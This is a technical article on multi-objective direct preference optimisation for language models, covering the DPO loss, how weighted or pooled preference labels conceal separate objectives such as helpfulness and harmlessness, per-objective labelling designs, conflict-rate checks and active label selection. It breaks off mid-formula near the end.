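# Multi-objective direct preference optimisation with a separate component for each objective

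## How DPO merges several objectives into one reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers usually apply it once a model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, more honest, less dangerous, or better in some other respect the people marking them cared about. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that score well. With DPO, they train the language model on the comparisons directly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A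 Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that RLHF requires four models in memory at once, while DPO requires two.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are different qualities, and a response can do well on one and badly on another. DPO gives the developer only a single number per response because of how its loss is derived.

### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the annotator preferred, and the response $y_l$ that lost. Annotators are not perfectly consistent, so the method requires some account of how likely each choice is. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Under it, every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

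$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 82% when it is 1.5. When the difference is 0, each response is equally likely to be preferred.

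Next, what should a language model do with such a reward? The standard goal, which DPO shares with RLHF, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, written as the probability it gives to each response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model at the start of training. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if that response scored well only because of an error in the reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call the penalty crucial for keeping outputs diverse and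 avoiding over-optimisation of the reward.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

We can check this by rewriting the goal in terms of $\pi_r$, which gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi_r$. The best model is therefore $\pi_r$, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them to sum to one. Nobody can compute the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response.

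The trick behind DPO is to use this equation backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when one subtracts their rewards, the term cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

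What remains is to put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace the ideal $\pi_r$ with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotators' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

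That is an ordinary classification loss. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. When the difference on a pair reaches 0.5, the loss on that pair falls to 0.47.

The implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, is the score that a DPO-trained model assigns to a response without a separate reward model. Zhou and colleagues restate the 2023 paper's result that two reward functions produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal model if they differ only by a term $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt. Only the difference in implicit reward between two responses to the same prompt is therefore meaningful, so a reward of 3 on one prompt is no evidence of a better answer than a reward of 2 on another.

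A developer can break DPO's implicit reward down by token, but this doesn't separate the objectives. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that the model writes one after another, so the implicit reward is too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this to show that a DPO model assigns credit to individual tokens. That may help a developer find the sentence that lowered a response's score, but it doesn't show whether the sentence was unhelpful or harmful. The implicit reward is also less reliable away from its training data, where Xiao and colleagues rate DPO's generalisation as weak and that of a separately trained reward model as strong.

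### Objectives, weights and the Pareto front

Call each quality on which people judge responses an objective, and give each its own reward, $r_1,\dots,r_n$. The simplest way to get one reward out of several is linear scalarisation, which means taking their weighted sum:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1.$$

The list $\mathbf{w}$ is the weight vector. With $r_{\mathbf{w}}$ in place of $r$, everything in the derivation above goes through unchanged.

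Take a user who asks how to clear a blocked drain. Response A names the products and the quantities but omits that two of them give off toxic gas together. Response B is vaguer and carries the warning. Suppose A's reward is higher than B's by 1.5 in helpfulness and lower by 1 in harmlessness. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the combined difference is

$$0.6\times 1.5+0.4\times(-1)=0.5,$$

so A wins, and the Bradley-Terry model puts its chance of winning a comparison at 62%.

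Which response is better depends on the weights. If $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, the combined difference is $2.5w-1$, which is negative when $w$ is below 0.4. A children's homework service and a plumbing firm could reasonably prefer different responses, and more data would not tell a developer which weight is correct. The effect of the weights also depends on the scale of each reward. Rescaling the harmlessness reward so that the same gap counts as 2 instead of 1 would reduce the combined difference at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 from 0.5 to 0.1.

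No single weight vector is right for everyone, so researchers usually aim for a set of models. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model improves on it in one objective without doing worse in another. If one model scores 1.5 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, a model that scores 1 and 0.5 is off the front because the first scores higher on both, but a model that scores 2 and 0 may be on it. Each weight vector picks out one optimal model, so a developer can trace a front by varying the weights. Zhou and colleagues did this for helpfulness and harmlessness with six weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. When they compared their method with RLHF, they also tracked the KL divergence from the reference model, reasoning that a slightly higher reward is not necessarily desirable if the divergence is much higher. They list linear scalarisation as a limitation of their work, since it assumes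 that human preferences combine linearly. That assumption fails for someone who would not accept a toxic-gas accident in exchange for any gain in helpfulness, however large.

### One total fits many splits

A developer who has only the trained model can compute its implicit reward difference between A and B, which is 0.5 here, but cannot recover the separate differences in helpfulness ($h$) and harmlessness ($s$). Every pair of values on the line $0.6\,h+0.4\,s=0.5$ gives the same total. The differences could be +1.5 in helpfulness and −1 in harmlessness, or +0.5 in both. A could even be the less helpful response, with −0.5 in helpfulness and +2 in harmlessness.

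The optimal model's probabilities show this loss of information. With $\beta=0.1$, a combined difference of 0.5 means that training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{5}$, about 148. In the first split, helpfulness contributes a factor of about 8,100 and harmlessness a factor of about 0.018. In the second, the factors are about 20 and 7.4. Both pairs have the same product, and the model's probabilities contain only that product. The objectives conflict sharply in the first split and agree in the second, so a person can't tell from the probabilities whether the model is trading safety for helpfulness.

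More comparisons of the same kind do not help separate the two rewards. For any function $g(x,y)$, adding $g/0.6$ to the helpfulness reward and subtracting $g/0.4$ from the harmlessness reward leaves the weighted sum unchanged for every response to every prompt. The preference probabilities are then unchanged too, so no dataset of overall preferences can distinguish the old pair of rewards from the new one. This assumes that the developer knows the weights. If the weights are unknown, the range of possible splits is wider.

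Inferring the weights from the parts and the total is much easier than inferring the parts, which the weights and the total do not determine. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025) gives the example of hotel surveys in which guests rate the price, location and amenities and also give an overall rating. The weights can be inferred from how the overall rating depends on the other three. In the drain example, one pair is enough. If the parts are +1.5 for helpfulness and −1 for the other objective, the total is 0.5 and the weights sum to one, then the weight on helpfulness must be 0.6.

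### Pooled labels do not even give the weighted sum

The example so far has assumed that annotators weigh both objectives and report an overall verdict, but many datasets are built differently. Anthropic's widely used HH-RLHF dataset has one subset in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest response and another in which they chose the less harmful one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains that when developers combine the two subsets, the objective behind each label becomes "hidden context", meaning that it affected the annotator's choice but the reward model never receives it as input.

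Pooling the labels for different objectives gives a different reward difference from taking a weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose 60% of the labels on the drain pair come from people judging helpfulness and 40% from people judging harmlessness. A wins 82% of the first group and 27% of the second, or 59.8% overall. Matching that share requires a reward difference of about 0.40, whereas the weighted sum was 0.5. Pooling can also change which response wins. If a response is worse by 2 in helpfulness and better by 4 in harmlessness, the weighted sum favours it by 0.4, but it wins only 46% of the pooled labels. This happens because the sigmoid flattens at large differences. A harmlessness difference of 4 already wins 98% of the harmlessness labels, so a larger difference could add hardly any more.

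Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, reward learning on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats an alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO. The paper covers types of annotator rather than objectives, but the mathematics is the same, with a hidden reward behind each label. One of its examples has two types of annotator and three responses, one of which is middling for both types. Raising the frequency of the middling response among the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. The balance between helpfulness and safety should not depend on how often a third response is sampled.

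### What would make the parts recoverable

A developer who wants the parts needs either more information in the labels or assumptions that rule out the unwanted splits.

Pooled data still contain some evidence of the conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the combined HH-RLHF data to train reward models that output a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of one score. The models' uncertainty showed where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, even though the comparisons weren't labelled by objective. A wide distribution can therefore warn a developer of a conflict, but it doesn't identify the objectives involved or how much each contributed, such as +1.5 from helpfulness and −1 from harmlessness. The approach also assumes that each response has a single score distribution that governs all its comparisons.

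Without assumptions that link one comparison to the next, it is impossible even to detect that preferences conflict. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study anonymous two-way choices and consider three explanations for an even split. Every annotator may be equally unsure, half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or nobody may have a preference but everyone had to choose. All three produce exactly the same data. Asking the same annotator twice makes the firm split identifiable, and allowing annotators to abstain reveals the forced choices. The study is about the source of disagreement and tests its theory only on synthetic data, so the result does not transfer directly to objectives. It does support the point that the format of the labels can be a problem even when there are enough of them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)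 reports a similar conclusion from work by Chidambaram and colleagues on DPO, where binary labels from groups with different preferences mix signals, and separating them requires additional structure, such as a third answer option.

The most direct remedy is to label each pair separately for each objective. Helpfulness and harmlessness then each have their own Bradley-Terry model and reward difference, so neither has to be inferred from a total. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a related remedy, labels that record the reasons behind a preference. Shirali and colleagues provide some evidence of how much extra information helps. They prove that the average reward across user types cannot be learned from anonymous labels, but can be learned when every type labels every pair. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on HH-RLHF data that they had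 relabelled with three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. When one randomly chosen type labelled each pair, the DPO model's ranking agreed with the average reward in 67.4% of test cases. With labels on which all three types agreed, it did so in 71.7%.

That gain is modest given how much labelling it required. All three simulated types judged each pair, repeating if necessary until they agreed, so each label took at least three judgements. The loss that guarantees the right answer also ignores every pair on which the types disagree, and the accompanying theorem shows that any DPO-style loss with the same guarantee must do so when there are more than three types. If the types are read as objectives, the ignored pairs are those like the drain pair, where separate objectives matter most. Shirali and colleagues suggest an indirect route, in which developers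 train a reward model for each type and relabel the data with the average.

### Recovering the parts or building them in

A developer can look for the separate objectives in a reward after training or build them in beforehand. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) takes the first approach, fitting candidate objectives to a finished reward on the assumption that a simple function of a few objectives approximates it. In the second approach, the developer assigns one component of the training set-up to helpfulness and another to harmlessness, and trains each on its own labels. This avoids guessing which split is the true one but requires more labelling. A component may still not match its name. If annotators judging helpfulness mostly reward length, for example, the helpfulness component will track length.

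Four places can hold this structure.

- **The loss:** the developer computes a separate DPO loss on each objective's pairs and trains one model on their weighted sum.
- **A reward margin:** the preference pairs come from one objective, and reward models for the others shift the difference inside the loss, as in multi-objective DPO (MODPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues.
- **The input:** a single conditioned model receives the weight vector along with the prompt, so that a user can change the balance without retraining.
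- **The parameters:** each objective gets its own output head, the last layer that turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, or its own adapter, a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model.

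## Labels for each objective, and what they show before training

A developer who wants separate components first needs labels for each objective, because a component can learn to track harmlessness, for example, only from judgements of harmlessness. The number of labels needed depends on the design.

| Design | What it needs | Can each objective have its own prompts? | Labels for 10,000 pairs and $K$ objectives |
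|---|---|---|---|
| Separate losses | A preference dataset for each objective | Yes | $10{,}000K$ |
| MODPO | One preference dataset, plus a reward model or scores for every other objective | Yes, since a reward model can score any pair | 10,000 with ready-made reward models; $10{,}000K$ if each reward model needs 10,000 pairs of its own |
| Conditioned model | Labels or scores on every objective by which users will steer it | Only if reward models fill the gaps | $10{,}000K$ |
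| Separate heads or adapters | A preference dataset for each objective | Yes | $10{,}000K$ |

Each label in the last column is one verdict on one pair for one objective, so two objectives need 20,000 labels and five need 50,000. The exception is MODPO with ready-made reward models, which needs 10,000 labels however many objectives there are. For each extra objective, a reward model must score both responses in every pair, which adds 20,000 scores but no human labelling.

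Public reward models exist for common qualities such as helpfulness and safety. For a less common one, such as following a hospital's own clinical guidelines, the developer would have to train a reward model, which would remove most of the saving. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained MODPO models for seven pairs of objectives and trained a new reward model for the second objective each time.

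With separate losses, heads or adapters, a developer can combine two existing datasets that have no prompts in common. But no pair is then labelled for both objectives, so the developer cannot count how often the objectives disagree.

The figure of $10{,}000K$ overstates the labelling effort if one annotator can give several verdicts after reading a pair once. Suppose it takes two minutes to read a prompt with two responses and 20 seconds to give each verdict. Labelling 10,000 pairs on five objectives would take about 610 hours if one reader gave all five verdicts on each pair, compared with about 1,940 hours if five separate readers gave one each. However, a single annotator who likes a response overall may favour it on every objective, which would make the five labels less independent than they look.

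Scoring single responses can take fewer annotations than comparing them in pairs. Four responses to one prompt form six pairs, so four scores can replace six comparisons. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would need about 6,700 scores per objective. Ties reduce this advantage because two responses with the same score give no preference. In one dataset that Tsoi and Dönmez used, annotators scored responses from 0 to 4, and only 11,256 of 48,888 training pairs gave a preference on both helpfulness and complexity.

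### Where the labels come from

Four public datasets recur in experiments on multi-objective DPO. Two of them, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, belong to the same family and cover helpfulness and harmlessness. The papers that introduced them present both as human-preference datasets. Many of their prompts are questions that a model could answer harmfully. Researchers use them when they want objectives that actually conflict.

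HelpSteer has human scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on responses to 10,459 prompts. UltraFeedback covers 63,967 prompts, about six times as many, because OpenAI's language model GPT-4 scored the responses instead of people. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness.

Machine scoring removes most of the cost in the table above, but it also means one model's biases affect every objective at once. If GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher marks, it may do so for both honesty and helpfulness, and the two sets of labels will then agree because of length rather than either quality.

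### Two checks before training

One model can improve on two objectives that reinforce each other, but when objectives compete, the developer has to choose a balance. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measurements that need few resources can distinguish these cases before any preference training.

One is the conflict rate, the share of jointly labelled pairs on which the two objectives prefer different responses:

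$$\text{conflict rate}=\frac{\text{pairs on which the objectives prefer different responses}}{\text{pairs on which both objectives have a preference}}.$$

Two unrelated objectives would disagree on half of all pairs, so the baseline for the conflict rate is 50%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found a rate of 53.83% for helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails, and they describe the two objectives as strongly conflicting. Compared with the baseline, the objectives look closer to unrelated than to opposed. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) interprets a similar figure this way. One of its reward models for summary quality ranked 43.8% of response pairs in the same order as its reward model for faithfulness, and the paper calls the two orderings almost independent. Unrelated objectives still cause problems in training because they favour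 opposite responses in half of the pairs.

Conflict rates from different papers are hard to compare. For HelpSteer, Li and colleagues report that 17.94% of pairs have a conflict among the five objectives, while Tsoi and Dönmez report 22.6% for helpfulness and verbosity alone. The two figures cannot both be right for the same set of pairs, since any pair that conflicts on helpfulness and verbosity also counts as a conflict among the five. Tsoi and Dönmez drop ties, which shrinks the denominator and probably accounts for much of the gap.

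The other measurement is the Pearson correlation between the two objectives' scores on the reference model's responses. The reference model writes one response to each of 400 prompts, and a reward model scores every response on both objectives. The study used ArmoRM, a public reward model that gives separate scores for many qualities. A correlation near 1 means that responses that score high on one objective also score high on the other.

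The conflict rate compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas the correlation compares responses to different prompts. The correlation could therefore be high simply because a model answers easy questions helpfully and correctly, and hard questions unhelpfully and wrongly. That would not show that the more helpful of two answers to the same question is also more correct.

For each pair of objectives, Tsoi and Dönmez then trained MODPO models at five or six weights on helpfulness, and counted the weights at which the model beat the reference model on both objectives. Helpfulness is the first objective in every row below. The verbosity pair appears twice because they trained it once to prefer longer responses and once to prefer shorter ones.

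| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HelpSteer (human scores)** | | | |
| Correctness | 0.981 | 2.7% | All 5 |
| Coherence | 0.911 | 6.7% | All 5 |
| Complexity | 0.095 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity, longer is better | −0.162 | 22.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Verbosity, shorter is better | 0.162 | 77.4% | None |
| **UltraFeedback (GPT-4 scores)** | | | |
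| Honesty | 0.854 | 18.1% | None |
| Instruction-following | 0.879 | 16.4% | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.810 | 19.2% | None |

On HelpSteer the checks worked well. Correctness and coherence rarely conflict with helpfulness, and every model improved on both objectives. For example, with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the correctness model raised helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702 and correctness from 0.636 to 0.706. Complexity was an intermediate case. Mean helpfulness was above the reference at all five weights, but by as little as 0.005, so the count of two presumably excludes gains within the margin of error.

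The clearest trade-off was between helpfulness and conciseness. At a weight of 0.1, the model's responses averaged 41 words, against 202 for the reference model, and its helpfulness score fell to 0.573. At 0.8, they averaged 217 words and helpfulness rose to 0.696. The conflict rate of 77% predicted this trade-off, but the mildly positive correlation of 0.162 did not. Judging by the correlation alone, a developer would have expected these two objectives to conflict slightly less than helpfulness and complexity.

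### Length and repetition

The checks did not predict the results on UltraFeedback. All three pairs of objectives have high correlations and conflict rates below 20%, so both objectives in each pair should have improved together. Instead, every model scored below the reference on the second objective at every weight. Truthfulness fell from 0.602 to 0.507 at a weight of 0.1, and to 0.419 at 0.8.

A possible reason is that many of the models were rambling. The models trained for helpfulness and honesty averaged 786 to 897 words per response, compared with 234 for the reference model. At least 95% of their responses contained a repeated 4-gram (a run of four words or tokens), compared with 48% for the reference model.

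Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated the responses again with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeated 4-grams, without retraining the models. The average length fell by about half on both datasets. The HelpSteer scores barely changed, but the UltraFeedback scores rose by 0.137 for helpfulness and 0.125 for the second objective. The honesty and instruction-following models now scored higher on both objectives than the reference model, whose responses were regenerated in the same way. The truthfulness models still scored lower than the reference on truthfulness, at 0.543 to 0.574 against 0.595.

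Much of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback therefore came from how the models generated text. The reason the scores rose is less clear, because the new responses differ in wording and content as well as length, and the same reward model, ArmoRM, scored both versions. ArmoRM may simply penalise repetition, or the new responses may be better. Tsoi and Dönmez say only an independent evaluator could settle the question.

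They suggest that the labels are part of the cause, because GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback correlate more strongly with length than the human scores in HelpSteer do. HelpSteer also treats verbosity as a separate objective. This would explain why a low conflict rate can be misleading. If helpfulness and honesty labels both reward length, they will agree on most pairs, and training on either will produce longer text.

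The study can't show that the checks work for human labels and fail for machine labels, because its two halves also differ in other ways. Tsoi and Dönmez started from Llama-2-7B for HelpSteer and from Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback. They trained the HelpSteer models for 1,000 steps and the UltraFeedback MODPO models for 400. At eight examples per step, those 400 steps covered about 3,200 of the 345,414 training pairs. Raising the maximum text length in training from 512 to 2,048 tokens kept far more pairs in both datasets, but it made the HelpSteer models' responses shorter and the UltraFeedback models' responses longer.

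Each model was also trained only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with the random seed. All the scores come from reward models rather than people, and ArmoRM's training data include HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. With eight settings from two datasets, the study supports using the checks to pick out pairs of objectives for a closer look, but it does not give a threshold for safely deciding that two objectives are compatible. Anyone who uses the checks should also measure the length and repetition of the trained model's responses.

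### Choosing which labels to buy

Both checks need labels, and a developer with a small budget may not be able to label every pair for every objective. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes OGC-DPO, a method for choosing which labels to request. It treats each combination of a response pair and an objective as a separate query, so the developer can get a label for which response is more harmless without also paying for one on which is more helpful.

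In the experiments, training ran for six rounds with 300 labels in each, or 1,800 in total. One round works as follows.

1. The current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts. These form 3,000 pairs, so with two objectives there are 6,000 possible queries.
2. For each pair, the method calculates $q$, the probability that the first response wins according to the current model's implicit reward.
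3. For each objective $k$, it also calculates $p_k$, a prediction of the label that an annotator would give. The prediction comes from an adapter trained with DPO on the labels already bought for that objective.
4. It scores every query by how much the label should change the model and by how new that change would be.
5. It picks the query with the highest score, lowers the scores of similar queries for the same objective, and repeats until it has 300.
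6. Annotators supply the 300 labels. The developer updates the adapters and trains the model on a separate DPO loss for each objective, combining the gradients with CAGrad-Clip, a technique from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026).

In the first round, the adapters have no labels to learn from yet, so the method picks 300 queries at random, with an equal number for each objective.

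The score in step 4 comes from the gradient of the DPO loss. Before the label is known, the expected gradient on a pair is $(q-p_k)\,h$, where $h$ is the gradient of the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. Only the factor $q-p_k$ changes between objectives. In the drain example, suppose the current model gives A a 62% chance of winning, while the adapters predict 82% for helpfulness and 27% for harmlessness. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.35, so a harmlessness label should change the model more. If the model's probability matched the prediction for an objective, the gap would be zero and the model would probably learn nothing from the label.

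To measure novelty, the method compresses $h$ to 4,096 numbers and rescales it to length one, which gives a vector $\phi$. For each objective it keeps a matrix $V_k$ of the directions that earlier labels have covered. The full score is

$$u_k=|q-p_k|\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top}V_k^{-1}\phi}.$$

At the start, $V_k$ is the identity matrix, so the square root equals 1 and the harmlessness query scores 0.35. Choosing a query adds $(q-p_k)^2\phi\phi^{\top}$ to the $V_k$ for its objective. An identical query would score 0.33 after one choice and about 0.23 after ten. The helpfulness score for the same pair would not change, because helpfulness has its own matrix.

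Vu and colleagues compared this with choosing queries at random, using the same number of labels. The table gives the average reward over all objectives, first for random choice and then for OGC-DPO.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF (2 objectives) | UltraFeedback (4 objectives) | HelpSteer (5 objectives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 → 10.72 | 79.69 → 80.01 | 69.46 → 69.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 → 8.71 | 78.05 → 78.70 | 69.38 → 69.67 |
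| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 → 9.66 | 75.22 → 75.46 | 67.86 → 67.97 |

OGC-DPO was ahead in all nine settings, but only one of the gains is large. The rewards for PKU-SafeRLHF are on a different scale from the others, so each gain is better compared with the spread between evaluation runs. For Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, the gain of 1.35 is many times OGC-DPO's spread of 0.06. For the same model on HelpSteer, the gain of 0.09 is smaller than the spread of 0.14. These spreads come from three evaluation seeds, so they don't include the variation between training runs.

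With Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, random choice beat two published selection methods, ActiveDPO and APO, which scored 8.56 and 8.61. Those methods used each round's 300 labels on 150 pairs, labelling each pair for both objectives, while random choice drew its queries one objective at a time. Some of its advantage may therefore come from spreading labels over more pairs, which a developer can do without any of the methods described above.

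Public reward models, rather than people, labelled the data in these experiments, and the same models scored the final responses. The simulated annotator chose the first response with probability $\sigma(R_0-R_1)$, where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the two responses' raw reward-model scores. For UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the scores came from ArmoRM and ran from roughly 0 to 1. In one HelpSteer example that Vu and colleagues discuss, the better response leads by 0.0195 on helpfulness, so it would get the label only 50.5% of the time. The PKU-SafeRLHF scores cover a much wider range, and a lead of 5 gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Most of the UltraFeedback and HelpSteer labels may therefore have been close to random, in which case no selection method could have gained much from them. This may explain the small gains with four and five objectives better than the number of objectives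 does.

The comparison also assumes that each verdict costs the same. Vu and colleagues note that counting pairs rather than verdicts would be fairer if one annotation returned verdicts for all objectives. OGC-DPO would then lose much of its appeal, because an annotator would be paid to read a pair but would judge it on only one objective.

### Whether to drop conflicting pairs

OGC-DPO tends to choose pairs on which the objectives disagree, although its score has no term for conflict. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of those it chose on PKU-SafeRLHF. The model has only one preference per pair, so it cannot agree with both objectives on a pair like the drain example. With predictions of 82% and 27%, at least one of the two gaps must be 0.275 or more, whatever the model's preference. Where the objectives agree, the model can learn to agree with both, and the gaps shrink to zero.

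Other researchers regard conflicting pairs as a problem. Li and colleagues trained models on datasets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. More conflict gave a worse Pareto front with both MODPO and DPO soups, a method that trains one model per objective and averages the weights. At 90%, the DPO soups scored little better than the model before preference training.

Li and colleagues overstate the conflict when they explain this by saying that the two objectives' losses are exact opposites on a conflicting pair. The gradients point in opposite directions, but their sizes change as the model learns. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the weighted loss on a conflicting pair is lowest when the model prefers the more helpful response with probability 0.6. Training on a conflicting pair can therefore teach the model how to balance the objectives, but not how to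 write a response that does well on both.

Li and colleagues call deleting the conflicting pairs "not a viable solution", since it would remove more than half of BeaverTails. They also found that data with less conflict generally gave models that were harder to steer, with scores that varied less as the weights moved from one extreme to the other. Instead, they have the model write a third response that beats both originals on both objectives, and train on pairs that include it. This raised average rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness.

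Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) made the stronger case for filtering in *Reward Consistency*, where they proposed selecting pairs in which the preferred response is better on every objective. In a later version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026), they took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it further for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, using either the original data, only the consistent pairs, or only the inconsistent ones.

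| Training data | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Original data | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Consistent pairs only | 90.96% | 43.35% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.12% | 74.12% |

Filtering fully protected harmlessness but lost about four-fifths of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues think the smaller amount of data may be the cause. Like Li and colleagues, they then replaced the conflicting pairs, sampling eight new responses per prompt and building consistent pairs from them. This gave 84.42% harmless responses and a helpfulness win rate of 71.13%. They also suggest allowing 5–10% of inconsistent pairs where strict consistency is hard to reach.

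Vu and colleagues tested deletion by running OGC-DPO with a rule that excluded conflicting pairs and used the same number of labels on pairs without conflict. The average reward fell in all nine settings. The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

This result contradicts the filtering experiment less than it seems to, because the two studies had different aims and measures. Xu and colleagues wanted to protect an objective that the model had already learned, and they measured it separately. Vu and colleagues trained on all the objectives at once and measured the average, which can rise while harmlessness falls. Their exclusion rule also removed the pairs that their selection method ranks highest, which put filtering at a greater disadvantage than it would have on a fixed, fully labelled dataset. A developer who must not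 lose any safety therefore has some reason to filter, but filtering could do more harm if the goal is a range of models that balance the objectives differently.

Filtering also gets harder as objectives are added. If the objectives were unrelated, two of them would agree on half of all pairs, but five would all agree on only one pair in sixteen. Real objectives are usually related, so they should agree more often. Even so, 58–80% of the pairs OGC-DPO chose on HelpSteer had a conflict among the five objectives.

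Some conflicts are not worth keeping. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) attributes conflicts mainly to poor data quality rather than to real trade-offs. Vu and colleagues give an example of each kind. In one pair, both responses refuse to help with a phishing website, but the one that also offers legitimate help with web design scores 16.87 higher on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness. In the other pair, two refusals with almost the same wording differ by 0.25 on helpfulness and 2.69 on harmlessness, in opposite directions. A filter based only on the direction of each preference would delete both pairs, but one that also used the size of the differences could keep the first and drop the second.

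A developer can also keep conflicting pairs and give them less weight. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, do this for a related problem, in which the preferred response does worse on a separate score such as length or correctness. Because they define conflict differently, their conflict rates are not comparable with those above. They set the average weight of the conflicting pairs before training, using the ratio

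$$\rho=\frac{(1-p_c)\times\text{average score difference on the other pairs}}{p_c\times\text{average score difference on conflicting pairs}},$$

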